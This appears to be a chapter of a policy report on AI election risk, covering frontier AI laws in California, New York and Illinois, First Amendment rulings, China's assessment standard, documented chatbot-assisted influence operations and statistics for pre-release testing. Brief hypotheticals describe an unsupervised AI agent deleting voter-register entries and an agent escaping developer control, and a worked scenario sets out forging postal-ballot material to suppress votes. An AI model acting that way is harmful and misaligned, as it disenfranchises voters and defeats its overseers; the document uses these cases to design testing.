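Election harm almost never meets both the harm threshold and the conduct requirement. Suppose a campaigner uses a model to write a false report that officials are burning ballots, and 60 people are seriously injured in the riot that follows. The number of injuries is high enough, but writing a false report at a person's request is not on the list of conduct. Now suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, breaks into a state's voter register and deletes entries. The conduct qualifies as a cyberattack, but thousands of people losing their vote is neither physical injury nor, on any ordinary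 reading, property loss, and restoring the register would cost far less than $1 billion.

An election-related incident could qualify in extreme cases, for instance if an agent escaped its developer's control and set off violence that seriously injured more than 50 people. A developer that tested only for such cases would learn little about more likely harms, such as forged recordings and wrong polling dates.

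The definition also excludes information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's marginal-effect argument. Even if the law covered political falsehoods, a developer could use it for any claim already circulating on websites.

### What California developers must publish

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and reviews these steps when deciding whether to release a model. The law does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks, so the developer largely sets the standard the state will judge it by.

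A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, the types of output it produces and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A report could list Spanish as a supported language, but the law does not require the developer to check whether the model's answers about voter registration are as accurate in Spanish as in English.

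SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with the framework. Both prohibitions exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. A false claim that a model had passed an election test would normally fall outside both, though consumer-protection law might apply.

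By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That list does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the review could bring more companies under the law without adding elections to the risks they must assess.

### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

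New York and Illinois have largely copied California's approach. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits. After its final amendments, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules under the Act. Those rules could specify what a risk assessment must contain, but the office probably could not add election harm while the Act is limited to catastrophic risk.

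Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) summarises the conduct the bill covers as help with weapons, autonomous attacks and escape from a developer's control. The legal result for the riot and the deleted voter entries would therefore be much the same in Illinois as in California.

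| Law | When it applies | What a large developer must publish about risk | Required outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of release | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | No; lawmakers dropped it during negotiations |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | Much the same as California | Yes, every year |

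The strongest check in the three laws is the Illinois audit, which lawyers at the firm Skadden describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It begins ten months before the 2028 presidential election. But the auditor examines whether a company has complied with its duties and its own framework. If the framework covers weapons and cyberattacks but not elections, an auditor can approve it without testing how the model answers questions about voting.

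The Massachusetts Senate passed its own provision in July 2026. That vote alone does not bind developers, because a bill also needs approval from the state's House of Representatives and, normally, the governor's signature.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws are a patchwork. Levi and colleagues call them one, while Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The second view fits better on elections, since none of the three laws covers them.

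Federal law could still displace all three. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard. A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would go further by creating a duty of care for AI companies, letting the federal government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block models would be close to preclearance, which the June order does not authorise. Whether that power covered election risks would depend on how Congress defined "unsafe".

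### Court rulings on election deepfakes

A law requiring developers to test for disinformation would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Three disputes in California illustrate these limits.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a mock campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to describe her as incompetent. California passed two laws that September. AB 2839 prohibited people from maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content, including certain fakes of candidates, in the months around an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

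In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal district judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck the law down in August 2025. He found that it regulated speech based on its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. He held that the law failed because it covered far more than defamation or fraud, and because people could answer a misleading video with speech of their own. Parodies were exempt if they carried a label, but the required text would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

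AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Mendez held that Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, overrode it. The ruling on AB 2655 therefore did not settle what the First Amendment allows.

AB 2839 punished the people who distributed a video, whereas a testing duty would apply to the company that built the model. A developer could measure how often its image generator produces a realistic fake of a candidate without stopping anyone from publishing a parody. *Kohls* would be a bigger obstacle if the law also required the developer to reduce that rate, because the easiest way to do so is to refuse requests involving candidates, which would block satire along with fraud.

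### Court rulings on compelled reports

*X Corp. v. Bonta* bears more directly on a reporting duty. A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social networks to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated certain kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. X Corp. sued, and in September 2024 the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that these reporting provisions probably violated the First Amendment.

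The court reasoned that a company cannot report how it defines disinformation without taking a position on a contested political subject. It treated the reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, even though the state described the law as a transparency measure. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

Another Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, from August 2024, concerned a requirement even closer to a pre-release duty. California required online businesses to assess whether new features could expose children to harmful content before offering them, and to plan how to reduce the risk. Businesses had to give the assessments to the state attorney general on request, but did not have to publish them. The court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about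 harmful speech and pressed them to restrict it.

Together the two appeal rulings would probably defeat a law that told developers to "assess and reduce the risk of disinformation" and left them to define the term. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, but federal courts in New York or Illinois could reach a different result.

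### How a testing duty might survive

Supporters of such a duty can reply that a law could require companies to disclose facts instead of opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test to rules that make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The number of times a chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline in 1,000 attempts looks like such information, and a company could report it without defining disinformation or commenting on any candidate. *NetChoice* offers some support for this argument, because the court in that case contrasted the assessments with duties to report plain facts, such as how many privacy requests a company has received.

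The Supreme Court also distinguishes speech about the rules for casting a vote from arguments about whom to vote for. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), it said it did not doubt that states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That statement does not settle how the law treats a chatbot's mistakes, because they are not intended to mislead.

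A more ambitious argument is that a model's output may not be the developer's protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. The decision is weak support for an election law because it is one district judge's preliminary ruling, and because the people who use the model and read its answers have rights of their own, even if the developer has no speech rights in the output.

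The argument from facts is better, but it covers only part of the problem. A duty to test answers about dates, places and identification requirements, and to report the error rate, has a reasonable chance of surviving. A duty to report how often a model produces "misleading political content" is much less likely to survive, because somebody has to decide what is misleading. A legislature might partly avoid this by specifying the exact request, such as one for a realistic recording of a named candidate conceding defeat, and requiring the developer to report only how often the model complied. The developer would then not have to judge whether the recording was harmful.

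### China's security assessment

Chinese regulators require the kind of judgement that American courts have objected to. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities if they offer the public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024.

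A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to run the assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and largely follows a 2024 technical document. It is a recommended standard ("GB/T"), so it is not binding by itself. But to register a service, a company has to satisfy officials who use the standard as their reference, which makes the system close to preclearance for public chatbots.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power, damaging the country's image, promoting separatism and spreading false and harmful information. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine. Companies build banks of test questions, draw random samples from them and count the acceptable responses.

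| Test | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated answers | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test stops a company from passing by having its model refuse all political questions. The model must answer nearly all of the test's questions, which must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Companies must also check a sample of 4,000 training data items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

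### Reading a pass mark

Under the second test, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions, so it can answer 15 forbidden ones and still pass. With a sample of this size, a model that would refuse 93% of all such questions, which is below the standard, would still pass about one time in ten by chance, when the sampled questions are easier for it.

A larger weakness of the 90% mark for generated answers is that a model could reach it while failing every question on one risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups. If a bank of 2,000 has only 50 on a given risk, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%.

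The same could happen with an election test. If a regulator set one pass mark for 1,000 questions and only 25 were about postal voting, a chatbot could get every postal-voting question wrong and still pass. A separate pass mark for each subject would prevent this, but each subject would then need more questions for its score to be reliable.

### When the state writes the answer key

China's standard shows that political content can be defined precisely enough to test with numbers. Testers can write questions, agree on how to mark the answers and repeat the test after each change to the model. But the score measures how closely the answers match the marking rules, which the government controls in China.

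A true answer can still fail under the first group of risks. An accurate account of the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example, could count as a failure, and DeepSeek's Chinese chatbot declines to discuss the subject. The standard also lists "false and harmful information" alongside subversion and separatism. Because the government judges what falls into each category, it can treat an embarrassing report as false, and a company that needs to register its product has little reason to object.

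In a democracy, the risk of testing a model against official answers depends on the question. An electoral authority sets the polling date, so its website is the right source for checking answers about when to vote. But if a user asks whether the last election was fair, or whether a minister took bribes, the government has an interest in the answer. Using official answers on those subjects would give the authorities of any country some of the power that China's regulator has. Testers could instead check whether an answer matches court findings and reports from several independent observers, although they would still have to choose the observers.

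### Australia's proposed legislation

Australia has changed its position on compulsory testing more than once. In September 2024, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. One would have required organisations to test models and systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. The proposed criteria for high risk did not mention elections but could cover them, since they included harm to society and the rule of law.

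The government did not turn the guardrails into law. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, together with a new AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. The government has since proposed AI Standards legislation, which does not yet require developers to test anything because it has not become law.

Any rule on political content would be controversial in Australia too. A separate bill in 2024 would have required digital platforms to manage misinformation and disinformation, including content likely to cause serious harm to the integrity of an election. Opponents called it a threat to free speech, and the government withdrew it that November because it lacked support in the Senate.

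Section 329 of Australia's Commonwealth Electoral Act prohibits publishing material likely to mislead a voter in casting a vote, which covers false instructions for filling in a ballot paper but not most false claims about candidates. It applies to published material and does not require developers to test a model before release. A testing duty modelled on section 329 would cover only the mechanics of voting, for which the Australian Electoral Commission already publishes the correct answers.

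## Identifying the foreseeable risks to an election

A developer has to choose which requests, voters and kinds of misuse to examine, because it cannot test for harm to an election in general. The laws leave most of that choice to the developer. A dated list of the risks, with the evidence for each, helps the developer defend its choices later and gives critics something specific to dispute.

### A chatbot six weeks before the vote

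Suppose a developer plans to release a chatbot with image generation six weeks before a national election in a country with 10 million voters. The developer expects 2 million users and 100,000 election-related requests a day, or 4.2 million requests by polling day.

Most of these requests will be innocent, such as questions about where to vote, what a party has promised on rents, or whether a rumour is true. A small share will come from people who want to mislead others, and many of those requests will look innocent too.

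Even if every user is a voter, only one voter in five will use the chatbot. Material made with it can reach the other four through social networks, messaging groups and newspapers, so the developer has to consider people who will never use it.

### From a request to a result

Harm to an election takes several steps. For example, a rival's supporter (the actor) asks a chatbot (the model) for a picture of a candidate taking an envelope of cash (the content), then posts it in a town's messaging group (distribution). Some readers think the picture is genuine (belief) and stay at home on election day (behaviour), and the candidate loses a close seat (the result). If any step fails, the harm doesn't occur. The model may refuse, nobody may share the picture, or the candidate may have been losing anyway.

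Six risks cover most of what a developer can foresee. Italics mark the links it can observe before release.

| Risk | Actor | Model and content | Distribution | Belief and behaviour | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about how, when and where to vote | A voter asking in good faith | *A false date, place or rule* | *The chatbot's own answer* | The voter trusts it and misses the deadline | Lost votes |
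| Mass-produced false text | A campaign, a foreign agency or a hired firm | *Hundreds of versions of one false story* | Fake accounts, websites, real news outlets | Readers believe it and switch or stay at home | Shifted votes, less trust in the count |
| Fake images, audio and video of candidates | Anyone who wants a candidate to lose | *A forged picture or recording, or a script for one* | Social networks and messaging groups | Viewers think the candidate did or said it | Lost support for one candidate |
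| Political persuasion in conversation | A user, or a company that gives the chatbot a political aim | *Arguments fitted to the person* | *The conversation itself* | *The person changes their mind*, then perhaps their vote | Votes shift one way |
| One-sided treatment of parties or candidates | Usually nobody intends it | *Warmer descriptions of one party, or more refusals about another* | *Ordinary answers* | Users think less of one side | A small shift among many people |
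| Automated influence campaigns run by agents | An operator who sets a goal | *Software agents that plan, post, reply and adjust* | Accounts that the agents control | Voters see what looks like popular opinion | Any of the above, with fewer people needed |

The developer can observe what the model produces for all six risks, and it can also observe the delivery when the chatbot speaks directly to the voter. It can observe changes of opinion only partly, through experiments with volunteers. It cannot observe how a rumour spreads in a real campaign or how people vote.

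Some of these risks overlap, but they need separate entries because a model can pass on one and fail on another. A chatbot that argues equally well for every party might be very persuasive without being one-sided, while one that never tries to persuade anyone might still describe one party's scandals in more detail than another's. With mass-produced text, a person reads, selects and posts the output between requests, whereas software does this work in an agent-run campaign.

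### Evidence from documented misuse

A misuse is foreseeable if somebody has already tried it. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

A Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake clip, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government denied this, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*.

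The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the emails to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

OpenAI rated both campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the operators' own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports scores of 5 for the Russian campaign, 4 for the Iranian articles and 2 for the Iranian comments. The Russian score is the highest for any campaign OpenAI has disrupted. Another Russian campaign, built around a fake think tank and described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*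 (2026), only just reached 3.

The two Iranian scores are the most useful for a risk list. The same operators used the same product for both, so distribution probably explains the difference. Editors put the articles in front of an existing readership, while the comments had no ready audience. OpenAI found the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, had said earlier in an interview carried by LAist that AI helps with volume and translation, but that operators still struggle to get the material in front of people credibly.

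These scores do not measure how many people believed the material. An official denial shows only that officials took a rumour seriously, and OpenAI warns that the Russian operators claimed credit for events they had no part in. Neither campaign was mainly about an election. The Russian campaign mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The Iranian articles dealt with the conflict with the United States. The cases provide good evidence of methods that could be used to interfere in an election, but only weak evidence of electoral harm.

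These cases suggest what to test. OpenAI mostly saw the Russian operators writing internal reports to a superior, and asking for help with an email that offers an editor an article is a normal request. A test that only asks for propaganda would miss much of this work. The developer in the example might also leave fake audio off its list of risks because its chatbot produces no sound, but the chatbot could write the script for another company's voice generator.

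OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, although AI made some of the work easier. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and no one else can read all the conversations. One company's records are also incomplete, because operators move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, links a campaign that Anthropic exposed to an actor that OpenAI had already banned. A developer should therefore read its competitors' reports as well as its own logs. Public incident databases can also help. The OECD's monitor, for example, covers the think tank case in *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026).

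### Evidence from Spain's election

Company reports cover the accounts that a company catches, whereas fact-checkers start with what voters are sharing. Comprobado, an alliance of Spanish fact-checkers and news organisations, published 300 articles before the general election of 29 November 2026. More than 80 dealt with alleged fraud in postal voting, voting from abroad or the count, according to Martín Lorenzo (2026), in *29N*. More than 40 concerned images, statements or endorsements attributed to candidates.

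Much of the fraud material could be made without AI. One rumour was based on genuine photographs of cardboard boxes in Spanish consulates. People also accused the company Indra of altering the count, although Indra was not doing the counting. Others shared a video of the Socialist candidate, Pedro Sánchez, apparently dancing to a song called "I Will Dance on Your Grave" a few kilometres from the site of a rail accident that had killed 46 people. A different song was playing at the event, and anyone with basic editing software can change a soundtrack.

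Generative AI was used to make a video of the left-wing candidate Ada Colau singing and dancing, and Hernaiz (2026), in *No es Rosalía con el logo y las siglas del PSOE*, exposed an AI image of the singer Rosalía in a Socialist Party shirt. A test that covers only candidates would miss the Rosalía image. It would also miss a forged photograph of burning ballots, which fits the largest group of false claims in Spain. The developer should extend its third risk to celebrities, election officials and polling places.

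The fraud claims also peaked late. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports a study of nearly 1,200 election videos on TikTok, in which one in five alleged fraud, with a surge in the final week. Maldita.es' *¿Y el "pucherazo"?* (2026) found almost 85 posts a day on Twitter promoting the fraud story during election week. Navarro Sorolla's *La desinformación del 29N* (2026) includes the false claim, made on polling day, that officials were withholding the results. A developer releasing a model six weeks before a vote should therefore plan for the count and its aftermath as well as the campaign.

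Comprobado's figures are article counts, so they don't measure how many people believed each story. Its members choose the most widespread falsehoods, which Martín Lorenzo says keeps the articles roughly in proportion to what circulates. The details of these falsehoods are specific to Spain, so a developer elsewhere would learn more from its own country's fact-checkers and electoral authority.

### What experts expect

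Surveys of experts can identify risks before there is any record of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi survey answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. This is meant to remove disagreements caused by misunderstanding and to stop well-known experts from swaying the group.

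The experts considered 24 risks over five years. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks within their expertise, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as "global democratic collapse". Each expert then chose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most.

On that last question, 22.1% of the experts chose "Disinformation & influence", placing it third behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the concentration of power (23.5%). An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The five risks with the highest average severity did not include deliberate disinformation, but they did include false information that AI systems spread by accident. That risk scored 3.44, with an estimated 12.8% chance of catastrophe if nobody takes further precautions.

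A list of only propagandists and forgers would be hard to defend, since specialists rated accidental falsehoods among the gravest risks. They also held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly every risk. The percentages are of little use to the developer in the example, because they average personal judgements about the whole world over five years and cannot be converted into the chance that a particular chatbot will harm a particular election in six weeks.

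Experts can be wrong about the form a risk will take. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, analysts at the research company Graphika, recall that researchers expected AI to make influence campaigns more sophisticated, especially around elections. The campaigns they document instead rely on "AI slop", meaning cheap, low-quality material.

### New abilities

Records of misuse lag behind the newest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including influence operations. Only one case, which concerned illicit copying, involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Those models' safeguards may have helped prevent misuse, but a developer cannot treat a short record as proof of safety. The developer should list what the new model can do that its predecessor could not, and ask who would want to use each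 ability against an election.

In the example, image generation is the obvious addition. If the model can also operate other software over many steps, the developer should consider its use as an agent. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its report, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Running a network of political accounts needs similar planning and persistence. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports that an earlier campaign used Claude to help run more than 100 invented personas, and that the model did more than write their posts. A developer could not plausibly call an agent-run election influence campaign unforeseeable, even if it had never detected one.

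### One scenario in full

A listed risk can be tested once someone writes down how it would happen. The following scenario for the example combines mass-produced text with forged images, and its theme comes from Spain.

Two weeks before polling day, five supporters of one party want to lower turnout in a constituency where postal voters favour their rival. Anyone who has received a postal ballot in this country is not allowed to vote in person. The five have free accounts with a chatbot and no technical training. They ask it for a picture of torn mailbags behind a sorting office, "for a short film". They then ask for 200 short messages from worried residents, each in a different voice, and a memo in the style of the postal service admitting that ballots have gone missing.

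The five post this material in neighbourhood groups through 30 accounts. A local news site asks the postal service for comment and publishes its denial next to the picture, which spreads the rumour further. Two per cent of the constituency's 12,000 postal voters decide not to trust the post and go to a polling station instead. Officials there turn them away, so 240 people lose their vote.

Suppose the rival then loses by 150 votes. The lost ballots changed the result only if at least 196 of the 240 voters, more than four in five, supported the rival. The scheme could succeed at every earlier step and deprive 240 people of their vote without changing the winner.

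Before release, the developer can use this scenario to check whether the chatbot makes the picture and the memo, whether it refuses if the user states the purpose openly, and whether the 200 messages are different enough to pass as the work of different people. The developer can also check how much longer the group would have needed with tools it already had. The developer should also test the chatbot from the voter's side, because some people who see the rumour will ask the chatbot whether it is true. In a good answer, the chatbot would say that it has no confirmed report of a theft, refer the voter to the electoral authority and explain that a postal voter cannot switch to voting in person.

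The 2% and the 30 accounts are assumptions that no test of the model can confirm. The developer should record them as assumptions and give the reasons for choosing them.

### How lists go wrong

A list of risks copied from the last election fails when tactics change. In August 2026, *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) described a sham think tank that posed as American. A marketing firm hired by Israel's government had set it up, and over 100 reports appeared under its name in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. This changes the usual order, because the propagandist publishes the content first and the chatbot then delivers it to the voter. A developer using an old list would check whether its model writes propaganda on request, but not whether it repeats propaganda it finds online.

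There is evidence that chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin falsehoods. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) asked Claude about such falsehoods the way a typical user might. It repeated the false claims 15% of the time, citing Russian state-affiliated media in each case. In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited such sources in only 4% of answers to similar questions. If the chatbot in the example can search the web, its developer should be able to foresee this risk.

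A list of risks can also be too broad to test against. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, divide AI's risks to democracy into seven categories. The last, "systemic democratic fragility", includes complex interactions between models that might destabilise institutions. That may be a reasonable concern for a government, but testing a single chatbot could not show whether the risk was present. A developer that copied the seven headings would appear thorough without committing itself to anything. It would do better to turn a heading like "electoral misinformation" into a question with a right answer, such as whether the chatbot gives the correct voter registration deadline in every official language.

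The opposite mistake is to list only the risks the developer knows how to test. In the Delphi study, 21.6% of the experts put "loss of consensus reality" among their three greatest concerns, almost as many as chose disinformation. No standard pre-release test measures whether a chatbot will leave a country less able to agree on basic facts, so a developer could easily omit this risk. Anyone reading the test results may then assume that the developer tested for it and found no problem. The developer should keep the risk on the list, mark it as untested, and name the signs it will watch for after release, such as a rise in questions that assume an election was stolen.

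## Testing what a model says and produces about elections

A developer tests for a risk on its list by writing related requests that a model can handle well or badly. Three kinds of test cover most of what a chatbot can say or make during a campaign.

| Test | Example request | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "I've lost my postal ballot. Can I vote in person?" | A false or outdated rule, or a missing one that the voter needs |
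| Compliance | A memo in the postal service's style admitting that ballots have gone missing | The model writes it |
| Even-handedness | An essay defending the government's rent policy, then one defending the opposition's | One essay is much weaker, or the model refuses only one of them |

### Writing the questions

Questions that test a model's accuracy should come from real users where possible. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of the US midterms by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Its researchers took popular searches from Google's autocomplete and kept the exact wording. A developer can get even better questions from the logs of its earlier models, once it has removed personal details.

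Each question needs an answer key that gives the correct answer, the official source and the date somebody last checked it. The key should also list the facts an answer must include. In the earlier example, a chatbot could give a postal voter the right address for the polling station without mentioning that postal voters can't vote in person. It would have made no false statement, but the voter could still lose their vote.

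Ordinary questions reveal little about deliberate misuse, so specialists have to write hostile requests. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes combining in-depth testing by experts with large automated tests. A developer should report results on hostile requests separately, because a model that fails 10% of the hardest requests specialists can devise won't necessarily fail 10% of ordinary ones.

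### Languages, regions and versions

A good result in English may not carry over to other languages. IFPG asked chatbots the same voting questions in English and Spanish. In Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In Russian and in Chinese, the chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time.

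Results can also vary by region within a country. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US non-profit States United, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries who was running for various offices. Every written answer about Arizona's race for governor left out at least one candidate, compared with 44.4% of those about Pennsylvania's. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still filing.

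The developer also has to decide which version to test. The AI Democracy Projects (2024) tested models through APIs and found many wrong answers to voters' questions. Meta objected that the public used its Meta AI assistant, not the bare Llama 2 model. The objection was fair for Meta's own users, but other companies build products on the bare model, and their users don't get Meta's protections. A developer should therefore test both the bare model and its own product, including the free version with default settings, which is what most people use.

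### Grading the answers

Graders need a rule for separating trivial errors from serious ones. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters), offers a good model, although it covers news in general. Its graders rated an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Twenty-two broadcasters put 30 questions to four assistants in 14 languages, and 271 journalists graded the 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, and project teams then rechecked every significant problem.

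In that study, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because its sources were missing or did not support its claims. But Gemini did best on factual accuracy. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 94 of its 675 answers (14%), compared with 20% of ChatGPT's. A developer that publishes only one combined score could make the same product look like the best or the worst, depending on what the score includes.

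### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the developer in the example draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank that resembles real use, and graders find no bad answers. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. This 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the bound.

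At the expected 100,000 election requests a day for 42 days, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 12,600 bad answers. The real number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 12,600. To lower that upper bound to 126, the developer would need 100,000 trials without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what people will really ask. If every question is short, polite and in the national language, the test doesn't measure how the model handles long, angry or foreign-language requests. Even if the questions are representative overall, the bounds are wider for smaller groups of questions. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions are in a minority language and the model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate in that language is still about 6%. Asking 100 questions ten times each shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't provide the same evidence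 as asking 1,000 different questions.

A result with some failures needs a range too. Twenty failures in 1,000 trials is a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Over the six weeks, that range would mean roughly 52,000 to 129,000 bad answers.

### Answers about voting and candidates

Tests since 2024 give conflicting results on how much chatbots have improved. In autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT. It found none in the 402 responses it collected in January and February 2026, but at least 79 of those were lists of links with no text to check. With at most 323 written answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.9%. The questions also covered only three states.

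IFPG's results from October 2026 are much worse. In a sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained an outdated or inaccurate statement, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

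ChatGPT had an error rate of 0% in the States United study and about 10% in IFPG's. The studies asked different questions at different times, and IFPG covered 63 close races across the country. IFPG's figure is probably the better guide to what voters saw, because IFPG used common searches and tested in the last weeks of the campaign. States United itself warned against relying on its 0% result, since 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor were incomplete.

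A third study supports part of IFPG's ranking. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports on 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs. It found at least one factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of those from xAI's Grok. On election questions the combined rate was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This measure penalises long answers because they make more claims, so a developer should also report how many claims it checked.

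Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) shows that a developer can publish a high score that doesn't measure accuracy. In its tests for the midterms, Anthropic asked more than 600 questions about the elections and reported that its Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them, respectively. This result is useful because a model without search has no information about recent changes, but a model can search and still give the wrong deadline.

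### Repeating known falsehoods

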